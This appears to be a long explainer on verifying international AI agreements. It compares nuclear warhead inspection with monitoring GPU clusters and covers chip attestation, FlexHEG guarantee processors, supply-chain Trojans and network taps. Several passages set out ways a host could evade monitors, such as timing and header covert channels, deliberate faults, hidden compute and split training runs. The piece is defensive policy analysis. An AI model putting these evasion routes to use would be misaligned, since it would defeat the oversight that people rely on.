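CONFIDANTE avoids the secret preload, but its latest procedure hides the counts from the inspector, and the MIT researchers have added a circuit that limits what their detector reveals. Both designs therefore include a small information barrier again. This barrier is much easier to examine than a computer, but an inspector still has to authenticate it.

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, combines an interactive zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning. This could bring back more of the old trust problem, because both sides would need to trust the software that runs the neural network.

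The approaches also require operators to position warheads precisely and keep a trusted reference warhead available. The parties have to agree on how many measurements to allow, since repeated measurements give the inspector more confidence but can gradually reveal what the host wants to hide.

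## Which lessons from warheads apply to GPU clusters?

A warhead stays still during an inspection and changes little over the years, whereas a GPU cluster does different work every second, and the inspector wants to know what that work was. Cankaya expects an AI verification system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even if it examines only a sparse random sample. People cannot do that by hand. By comparison, the American information barrier of 2000 took about an hour to produce six yes-or-no results for one object.

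The inspector of a cluster may also have harder questions to answer. Warhead equipment checks whether a physical quantity is above a threshold or matches a template. Missile inspectors also relied on physical measurement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25, which had identical first stages, although the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. A limit on the computing power used for training similarly concerns a measurable quantity. A ban on AI-assisted fraud is different, because the same model on the same chips can write an honest letter or a fraudulent one. Cankaya considers it clear-cut to check whether a model is on an approved list, but says that deciding whether its output is evidence of forbidden use takes judgement.

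A cluster also needs more devices. Cankaya's main instrument is the network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data link. For inference workloads, he suggests dividing the chips into monitored groups of a few hundred. With 250 chips per group, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need at least 400 taps, one for each group. In the table, the entries for GPU clusters come from Cankaya's working paper unless marked as inference.

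| | Warhead | GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector checks | One still object | Millions of pieces of work a day |
| What the inspector asks | Is a quantity above a threshold, or does the object match a template? | Similar questions, and also what a computation was for |
| Number of devices | One or a few per site | Hundreds in a large cluster (inference) |
| Time in use | Hours or days per visit | All the time, probably for years (inference) |
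| Realistic tests | Only the host has realistic objects, and they are secret | Anyone can buy chips and download models (inference) |
| Small leak to the inspector | May give away part of a weapon design for good (inference) | Even a few bits may do harm |

### The weaknesses of warhead equipment in a data centre

Hidden functions are a worse problem when the equipment has to analyse the data. The MIT circuit could count neutrons with about 500 ordinary parts, but such a circuit cannot run a large AI model. To judge what a computation was for, the parties need an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers that examines the host's secret records and releases only an agreed verdict. It would need fast modern processors and a lot of software. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The change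 was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He would not trust a chip, even after an inspection, unless the party relying on it had made and assembled it at home.

Digital data offer a way around this problem that radiation did not. Two processors that run the same calculation on the same bits should produce identical results, whereas two detectors never record exactly the same gamma rays, so a small difference between their readings proves nothing. In Cankaya's design, each party therefore uses its own processor, and no data leave until the results match. This works only if the processors don't share a weakness. It also gives the inspector's processor access to the host's secrets, which a host would never have allowed with a warhead.

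Realistic tests should be much easier to arrange than for warheads. An inspector can buy similar chips, download a public model, invent some user requests and practise at home. Cankaya's equipment would also use parts already on the market. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* calls for tests under real operating conditions and notes that Australia alone hosts 160 data centres, with 90 more in development. Such tests still won't show how well the equipment works on a rival's newest chips and private software. Cankaya points out that an attacker could also rehearse on a secret replica and use only the methods that proved reliable there, although these would still have to get through every layer of defence each time.

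British and Norwegian inspectors could not confirm that the object in front of them was the declared bomb. An AI model is easier to identify because it is a file. If the host gives the inspector a commitment to the weights when it registers a model, an exact comparison can later show whether the host is using the same file. This comparison needs no equivalent of a reference warhead and no tolerance for small differences between genuine items. One of Cankaya's example rules would require commitments to every version of a model that the developer saves during training.

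An exact match doesn't show what a model will do, and Help Net Security places that question outside the methods of arms-control diplomacy. It also doesn't show that the host's records are complete. Warhead inspectors similarly worry that there are undeclared warheads in another building, but in a cluster, the undeclared work could run on the inspected chips themselves, between declared tasks.

Custody of equipment is probably harder to maintain in a data centre. In the 2010 exercise, both sides lost sight of a bag of seals during a single visit. Monitors in a cluster would stay in the host's building for years while technicians replaced failed parts around them. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable state without physically guarding the equipment. He assumes constant watch over who enters and which devices they touch. But a data centre contains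 no plutonium or explosives, so safety rules should not limit inspectors to 75 minutes.

Random selection suits hundreds of cheap, identical devices better than a few expensive machines. It is weakest against a single altered device. If only one of the 400 taps in the example has been altered, an inspector who takes apart 40 has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it. For the simplest optical parts, Cankaya wants components that technicians can swap while the system is running, so that an inspector can send any of them to a laboratory at any time.

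Joint development would have to go much faster than it did for warheads. American and Russian experts took most of a decade to develop the AVNG, a machine that measured three properties of a metal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nuclear arms control had decades to refine its methods, whereas large-scale AI has had intense policy attention only since 2023. The technology is also very complex and changes quickly. Cankaya wants equipment that the parties can deploy within weeks or months, so he avoids anything that requires a newly designed chip. Equipment that monitors the traffic between machines might also remain usable through several generations of AI chips, but it is too early to know.

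Faults that leak information are worse in a system that runs all day. A malicious device can pass information to the inspector by failing on purpose, and Cankaya counts each such failure as one bit. With a million checks a day and one such fault per 10,000 checks (invented figures), the leak would be 100 bits a day. He therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before someone investigates.

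Correct answers can also reveal sensitive information as they accumulate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on arms-control scholarship to warn about this. A long series of individually harmless reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The host also has to consider what a rival might learn by analysing stored reports with the AI available in ten years. The problem is milder for warheads, because an inspection produces only a few answers about an object that hardly changes.

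### How much may leak, and to whom?

A warhead computes nothing during an inspection, so its owner has no results to get past the equipment undetected. In a data centre, the parties have to limit the host's hidden output as well as leaks to the inspector.

Limiting the rate of the host's hidden output may be enough. Cankaya thinks that keeping this output below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating it, and that a low enough limit can make undeclared use of the chips infeasible. At one kilobit per second, copying a model with a trillion 8-bit weights out of the data centre would take about 250 years. The host also could not secretly serve many users at that rate.

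But the same channel could carry a 3,000-character page in 24 seconds. A rate limit therefore protects much better against undeclared work with large results than against work with a short answer, such as the solution to a research problem. A few smuggled pages would hardly matter under an agreement that limits the scale of training, but they might be enough to violate a ban on particular research. Cankaya leaves open how much undeclared work would be practical at a given rate, and suggests that testers try to get some past a prototype.

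Leaks to the inspector are much less tolerable. In the auditing environment, programmable devices that the inspector controls work directly on model weights, customer data and training data. Cankaya writes that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could be consequential there. A few bits of a model's weights would be useless, but one bit can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the armed forces use a certain data centre. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits long and may unlock far more data. At one kilobit per second, a rate that might be acceptable for the host's hidden output, such a key would leak in about a quarter of a second.

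Cankaya thinks the auditing environment could fit into three server racks, which the host can guard far more carefully than a whole data centre. Every additional environment is another place where secrets could leak, but sharing one between several sites means that secret data have to leave the building. The network taps also need strict protection, because the inspector relies on them and they handle readable customer data. There may be hundreds of them, but they can be very simple, with no software and no need to interpret the traffic.

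Hosts of warhead inspections already demanded "total" confidence that nothing would leak, so the strict standard is not new, but the harm from a leak may differ. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states have historically cared most about leaks that create serious security risks, and less about trade secrets. Model weights can be both a trade secret and a serious security risk if leaked. They probably lose value faster than a warhead design because developers keep releasing better models, but leaking a customer's medical records or a military plan would still do harm after the next model comes out.

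### Has arms control produced any electronics that both sides trust?

Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, chips built for one fixed task). He also quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

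The published record supports Cankaya on complex systems, including the judgements of Kütt and Glaser and of Benz and Tolk, but he is too generous about simple ones. None of the best-known projects shows two rivals accepting even a minimal chip after a full examination. As of 2019 nobody had fully authenticated the Apple IIe barrier, and no pair of rivals has used the MIT circuit in an inspection. Elsewhere in the working paper, Cankaya names CIVET and TRIS as precedents for the auditing environment and describes CIVET as fully inspectable. A Russian team did study CIVET, but studying it falls well short of relying on it.

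The word "failed" also suggests a more determined attempt than was made. No treaty required the equipment, and the AVNG's delays were partly due to budgets and policy. Mutual trust in electronics remains unproven, but this history doesn't show that it is impossible.

This difference matters little for AI in the short run. Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to processors that both sides trust, and instead combine processors that only one side trusts with simple optical parts that both can inspect. That seems sensible because his timetable for deployment is weeks or months, and specialists have left the problem of mutually trusted processors open for thirty years.

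### Was politics the main obstacle?

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of verification that AI researchers often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and tries to detect promptly any diversion of material that could be used in a weapon. In arms control, states check each other under rules they have negotiated. These checks can be very intrusive, as under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the network of stations that detect nuclear tests. AI researchers usually borrow the IAEA model for overseeing computing within a country. An agreement between the United States and China would resemble arms control and would have similar problems with equipment.

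Panda and McKeon acknowledge that technology limited what states could verify, but say the main obstacles were domestic and international politics. The Center for Humane Technology instead says that nuclear agreements came about largely because of technology, since adversaries could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. The Lowy Institute likewise calls verification the central problem of Cold War arms control.

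Recent events support Panda and McKeon's argument. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key reasons, but does not list a lack of measuring equipment.

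Daley describes an older example in which the two obstacles combined. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The technology was inadequate, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed the inspections.

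Better instruments might have narrowed that gap, and Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the political options towards the end of the Cold War. But governments rarely seek an agreement because the equipment exists, even though equipment can make one possible once they want it. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya does not expect the possibility of verification alone to change states' current preference for faster AI development, but he wants the research done in advance in case leaders change their minds. Panda and McKeon also recommend preparing the technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider governing AI at home more urgent and would put it before international frameworks.

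### Planning for the worst case

Panda and McKeon also warn against worst-case thinking. When a technology could do enormous harm, governments struggle to stop thinking about the worst scenario. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and governments may now fear that a rival will reach a decisive level of AI first. AI verification papers, including Cankaya's, often start from the worst case too.

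Engineers find more of a device's weak points when they imagine an adversary, but it is dangerous for a government to refuse to sign an agreement until the device has withstood every adversary anyone can imagine. In Daley's example from the test-ban debate, opponents of a ban pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. This was true, but nobody knew how practical it would be to build such a cavity and hide the other evidence. Opponents chose the assumptions that made evasion look easiest, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the risk of getting caught.

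Daley expects the same dispute over AI and thinks it could reinforce itself. The host restricts access for fear of spying, which leaves the inspector with more doubt. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. Better AI makes it easier both to detect violations and to extract secrets from the same data, so a stronger monitor could make an agreement harder to reach. No AI agreement exists to test this argument, and the nuclear cases support the individual steps better than the full cycle.

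Whether a cluster is easier to verify than a weapon depends partly on what else it can be used for. Daley compares missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Clusters are somewhere in between. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

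Daley's main technical requirement is "filterability", which means the inspected party should be able to check what a monitor has collected, kept and disclosed, without relying on the inspector's promise to ignore the rest. This resembles the host's certification of a warhead barrier, but it continues for the whole life of the system. Recent research has measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says that achieving filterability for a large cluster against a hostile state is still conjecture.

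### The case for optimism

Harack and colleagues, in their 2025 report from Oxford, are more hopeful. Their estimate of five years for data-centre rules is part of a broader finding, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. To avoid relying on luck, they make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small sites too.
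- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can achieve.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that work in detail.

The assumption about training across many sites already creates problems for specific designs. In the comments on Naci Cankaya's LessWrong post, a reader asked whether his system would have to forbid such training, since data sent between sites might go to unmonitored computers instead. The reader suggested monitoring every site and requiring the fingerprint of data leaving one site to match that of data arriving at another.

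Part of the optimism comes from cryptography. Harack and colleagues reject the common idea that digital things are harder to verify than physical ones, and point out that the internet already depends on worldwide verification. Lawfare calls computation on private data a great improvement over earlier methods, in which inspectors tended to look at sensitive objects directly. Warhead barriers also aimed to keep sensitive information from inspectors, but they had to turn radiation into numbers before a computer could process it. AI data are digital from the start, so cryptographic methods can apply without that step. The comparison with the internet is weaker, because internet users mostly trust their own devices, whereas an AI inspector's equipment is in a rival's building.

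Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reached a similar conclusion from three types of nuclear agreement, finding that with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has managed. The preparations are substantial. Researchers need secure, private and affordable ways to check AI hardware, and states need an early, incomplete verification system whose gaps they can close quickly once there is political will. But nuclear arms control managed its difficulties partly by avoiding the hardest ones, such as confirming individual warheads.

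The Oxford scheme would involve a task of that harder kind. It combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and use to run private computations. None of the four pessimistic assumptions is about whether rivals can come to trust the same computer. The separate data centre would be vastly more complex than any warhead barrier. Within the few years that Harack and colleagues allow, the parties would have to find either a way to trust its chips or a design that works without that trust.

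## Can both sides trust security features built into AI chips?

Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of which code is running. They offer it because companies that rent computers from a cloud provider often don't want the provider's staff to read their data, but it also seems to do much of what an AI inspector needs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that countries could use such environments to test each other's AI models. The protected area could run only code that both had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets. But they warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

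### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

Suppose the host and the inspector have agreed on a program that answers users' requests and logs the computing power it uses. The inspector wants to know, from abroad, that a server in the host's data centre is running exactly this program. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the mechanism, which in simplified form has five steps:

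1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it, from the lowest-level firmware up to the agreed program. It combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
3. The program runs in the protected area. The chip encrypts the program's data before sending them to separate memory chips, so the host's own software, which manages the rest of the server, sees only scrambled data.
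4. The inspector sends a random number. The chip returns a signed statement that contains this number, the measurement and the firmware version.
5. The inspector checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer's root key, and compares the measurement with the expected one.

Engineers call this process attestation. In a common way of combining the hashes, the chip starts from a fixed value m₀ and computes, for each piece of software cᵢ,

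mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final value. The inspector can calculate the expected value off-site from the published source code, as long as everyone who compiles the code gets an identical program. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old statement made when the server was still running the right program.

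Nvidia's H100 has its own key, produces its own statement, and can encrypt its connection to the server's main processor. Large AI models need many chips, so the inspector has to check a whole group of chips and the connections between them. A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without requiring trust in the chip, but Gloria Z notes that it slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

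### Who could make the statement false?

A valid signature shows only that someone with a certified key signed the measurement. Whether the measurement is true depends on at least four parties.

| Party | What others trust it to do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Design a chip that isolates and measures code correctly, with no hidden functions | The chip leaks data or reports the wrong program |
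| Factory | Make the chip exactly as designed | Some chips contain an alteration that is not in the design |
| Holder of the root key | Certify only the keys of genuine chips | It forges statements without using a chip at all |
| Operator with physical access | Leave the hardware alone | Tampering exposes secrets or signing keys |

Gloria Z thinks the origin of the keys is the hardest part to accept. AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies, certify the keys in their own chips. A Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would have to rely on statements that a company under American jurisdiction could forge. If the same chips were in a Chinese data centre, an American inspector might be comfortable with the root key, but the Chinese host would worry about hidden functions. The parties could require signatures from several organisations, or derive each key from tiny physical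 irregularities in the chip so that the manufacturer does not have to supply it.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some current trusted execution environments, as Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports. The vendors do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about one of these studies, repeats that they are out of scope, and SecurityWeek reports the same position from AMD. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that Nvidia did not claim its version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

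This position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers because the provider has guards, locked cages and a reputation to lose. In an inspection, however, the host runs the building and may be trying to cheat. An inspector who relied on these chips would have to add seals, cameras or guards to cover what the vendors exclude.

### Gaps that an honest chip leaves open

The measurement may not cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's system for private AI, emphasised that some settings can change what a program does without changing its measurement. Even a complete measurement only identifies the program, so someone still has to read the code to check whether it follows the agreed rules.

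The host could also start a second protected environment on the same machine to run something else. The statement from the first environment would still be true but would not cover the whole machine. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, where the host hides 1 per cent of the work. The hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in a proposed treaty, in about 116 days. The inspector therefore needs a separate way to account for all the computing power.

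Despite these gaps, companies have started to use trusted execution environments to sell private inference, in which customers can check that the provider's staff cannot read their requests. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already have such systems. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published white papers on it.

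Two smaller providers had security incidents that same month, and neither attack required breaking the chip. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited faulty software inside the protected area. The code was public, and the company teemoon had pointed out part of the weakness in August, but its reviews missed the steps the attacker used. Miller, who has reviewed such systems as a volunteer, knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these providers, from 2025, and of no bug bounty that covers it.

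An inspector can't assume that anyone has examined open code, and would probably have to pay for a review. Commercial demand helps by making the feature common and giving companies a reason to fix mistakes. Gloria Z hopes governments can build on this work, but concedes that companies gain little from defending against the most extreme adversaries.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Another approach is to put a smaller, simpler processor next to the AI chip to check its work. This is the idea behind Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), proposed in a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), presents FlexHEG as a way for states to make and verify commitments while preserving their privacy and sovereignty.

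The smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, observes what the AI chip does, compares it with agreed rules, and signs a certificate if the work complies. The details of the work never have to leave the device. Petrie and Aarne favour building the guarantee processor into the network card, which connects the AI chip to the rest of the cluster. It can then read the traffic and recompute random samples of the chip's results without needing to see inside the AI chip. For a recent Nvidia chip with 192 main computing units, they want the guarantee processor to be about as powerful as one of those units.

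In the most detailed example, guarantee processors count the operations that went into training a model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends a result back. If each chip passed on only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, counting its operations twice and reporting 5,000. The guarantee processors instead pass on a list of how many operations each chip has contributed. A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, such a list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips in a cluster exchange.

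A developer might try to evade the limit by stopping a training run and presenting its result as fresh data for a new one. Petrie and Aarne would have incoming data delayed unless an auditor explained its origin. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and had to wait three months for the previous result, a developer would need over two years to reach 10²⁷ operations this way.

Counting chips and operations should be relatively simple once the guarantee processor has an accurate record of the computation. Recognising reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or confirming that a developer ran safety tests properly would take more research. The proposal would help least with rules about how people use a model's answers.

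A secure enclosure protects the guarantee processor and the AI chip from tampering. If the parties only want to verify past work, the enclosure only has to show a later inspector signs of tampering. If they want to prevent forbidden work, it also has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can get around the rules. The enclosure might surround one chip, a rack or a building. A small one has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from a single chip, while a large one contains more parts that can fail and need repair. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

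The rules are software, so the parties can change them. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it, such as four out of six governments (an invented example). Major changes could require more signatures than minor ones. If the device only verifies, updates can be voluntary, because each certificate states which rules it covers. Forcing a host to adopt new rules would require a chip licence that expires unless the host installs the update.

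Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They thought a research programme costing 10 to 100 million dollars could lead to retrofitted versions in two to four years if integration went smoothly. They estimated that chips with the system built in would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. Even if a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, this would not happen before the end of 2028.

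### Why might rivals still distrust the silicon?

The guarantee processor is a chip too, so the parties also have to trust its designer and factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the parties could adapt an existing design, create a new one together, or each supply their own processor.

Adapting an existing design would be quickest, and an open design would let everyone look for faults. But an open design can still contain a weakness that only its author knows about. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If the parties design the chip together, each side has to justify its choices to the other's satisfaction, which makes it harder to introduce a weakness.

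In Cankaya's design, each side supplies its own processor and the device locks if their results differ, so a backdoor in one processor is not enough to falsify a result. But either side could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor return a different result. The part that compares the results also needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different suppliers, but this would make cooling and repairs even harder.

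None of these designs helps if the factory makes a chip that differs from the design. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a chip's circuits) mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore station representatives of each bloc in the factory, send finished chips to randomly chosen test centres, and examine about one device in 1,000 in great detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the chance of picking at least one of them would be

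1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With ten altered devices, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Sampling therefore works much better against large-scale secret training, which needs many altered devices, than against model theft, for which Aarne and Petrie say a single one may be enough. The figures also assume that examiners will recognise an altered chip, which is doubtful if only its dopants have changed.

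*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), examined threats from design to manufacturing and concluded that "no single technique provides sufficient protection". It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do most harm. This suits FlexHEG fairly well, because the parties could concentrate their checks on a small guarantee processor instead of every circuit in the AI chip.

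Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral authorities to verify production, and ways to share data without exposing manufacturers' secrets. These measures could help countries with no chip industry, but Gloria Z points out that if an auditor is given access to a factory, people have to trust the auditor instead. The United States and China would probably each want their own people in the factory as well.

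### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia developed the H20 chip for China to comply with American export restrictions. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and that this one asked for explanations and supporting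 documents.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also opposed adding such controls in future, because hackers could exploit them and customers would lose confidence. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia accepts monitoring software if the customer knows about it and controls it.

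Outsiders cannot tell from the accusation or the denial what is in the H20. The regulator's reported evidence was thin, and trade may have motivated the summons as much as security did. But outsiders cannot confirm the denial, because the full design and manufacturing records are not public.

The Chip Security Act, the American bill behind part of the dispute, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview from November. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The ability to add tracking is not evidence that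 the H20 had it, but it is unlikely to reassure a Chinese buyer.

An inspector would want some of the same functions. Scher and Thiergart discuss location checks as a way to verify that declared chips stay where they should, and FlexHEG licences could stop a chip from working. Such a function is a backdoor unless the host has agreed to it and can examine it. Requiring several signatures would prevent one government from switching off another's chips by itself, but a host might still fear that the others would act together. A version of FlexHEG that only issues certificates would probably be easier to accept than one that can also disable chips.

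### Make the chip auditable, or do without it?

Gloria Z argues that hardware should be as open to inspection as the software that many rivals already share, such as the Linux operating system and standard encryption methods. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some open designs are already used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. She thinks most flaws in trusted execution environments can be fixed with enough testing and effort, but that the question of who should hold the root keys remains unsettled. Manufacturing also remains hard to inspect, even when the design is open.

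Cankaya and colleagues instead design their equipment to work without a processor that both sides trust, which is understandable given the record of warhead electronics.

Aarne and Petrie also allow each bloc to supply its own processor, so the two positions differ mainly over how soon the equipment must work and where it should be. Until a more trusted chip is ready, Aarne and Petrie would use the trusted execution environments in existing chips, backed by tamper-evident equipment, additional sensors and intelligence agencies looking for violations. That might be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat the equipment would be hard to hide. An agreement between rival states would be risky if it depended entirely on these chips.

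An auditable chip would still be worth developing for later, because a device next to the AI chip can monitor work that never leaves the cluster and could enforce a rule as well as check it. Aarne and Petrie propose testing the factory that makes the auditable chip by having intelligence agencies try to compromise production, with a reward if they succeed.

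## Can a network tap work without a chip both sides trust?

An auditable chip would take years to develop, so Cankaya and colleagues designed a monitor that works without one. It records traffic on the cables between the cluster and the outside world, without touching the AI chips. Hidden work is of little use to a host that cannot get the results out, and any results sent through these cables enter a record that the host must later be able to explain.

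The monitor, called the Secure Gateway Device, is the box from the example of the two rival states. It sends the inspector only commitments. When the inspector challenges a commitment, a replay in an auditing environment shows whether declared work produced the committed data.

The device does not stop the host from running hidden work or keeping the results inside the building. It also does not limit what the host sends in, because users' requests and files vary too much for a machine to rewrite them without harming the service, so the host could still send secret instructions to its own cluster. The records help indirectly, because the more chip time the declared work accounts for, the less remains for anything else.

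### Why tap the edge of the building?

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south", and traffic between the machines inside it "east-west". There is far less north-south traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates it for a group of 256 GPUs that serve a chatbot. At full speed they would produce about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and each token would leave in a message of about 250 bytes, most of it formatting:

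385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gbit/s

A cheap network card could handle this traffic. For 200,000 GPUs, the total traffic would be about 600 Gbit/s. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times greater, Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre is still unknown, but the estimate leaves a lot of room for error.

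East-west taps could catch the hidden work because they would record the intermediate results that chips exchange. But these links are much faster and tolerate almost no delay, so Cankaya expects that inspectors could only sample the traffic. He estimates that the taps would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the data centre's cost. Many of the shortest links are copper, which inspectors can't split passively. Taps between pods would also miss any work done within a single pod. Google links more than 9,000 of its AI chips into one pod, and a whole frontier training run could take place inside it.

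All north-south traffic has to cross the edge of the building, provided the host has no other outside connection. Cankaya and colleagues place the device just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. If the host also encrypts its internal links, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the host stores the keys so that an auditing environment can decrypt the data later.

Cankaya's later working paper uses smaller monitored groups, so the taps sit deeper in the network and the fastest traffic stays inside each group. The taps record requests, answers, file transfers and control messages.

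### One packet on its way out

Suppose the first word of a chatbot's answer is "Hello". The server wraps the word in about 200 bytes of standard formatting and sends it in a packet. The formatted word is the packet's payload. Network equipment uses the headers in front of the payload to deliver the packet and put it in the right order.

The packet first reaches the active warden, a component that rewrites traffic as it passes through. A sender could hide information in any header field whose value it can choose freely, so the warden sets padding to zeros. Other fields must stay unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection, so the warden overwrites these with random numbers. It keeps a table of its changes, which takes about 200 bytes per connection, so that it can translate the replies and keep the connection working.

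The warden also holds packets for about ten milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them no longer depend on the server. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, cites a calculation that timing alone could carry up to about 82,000 bits a second on an unprotected 1 Gbit/s link. Re-timing also removes signals hidden in the light itself, such as an unusual polarisation, because the warden turns the incoming light into bits and sends them out as new light. The delay is modest, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token.

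The hash processor then computes the commitment by hashing only the payload, partly because data centres do not usually store headers, and a host without them could not reproduce the hash. The packet continues to the user, and the hash leaves on a separate fibre.

The hash also passes through a re-timer on its way to the inspector. The re-timer prevents the hash processor from signalling through timing or unusual light. The device adds no timestamp, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide information. Instead, the host and the inspector each note when the hash arrives.

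Traffic entering the data centre goes through much the same process in reverse. The table shows who relies on each component and how the other side can check it.

| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Neither side has to trust it | Both compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| Random-number devices | Each side relies on its own | Neither device can determine the result alone |
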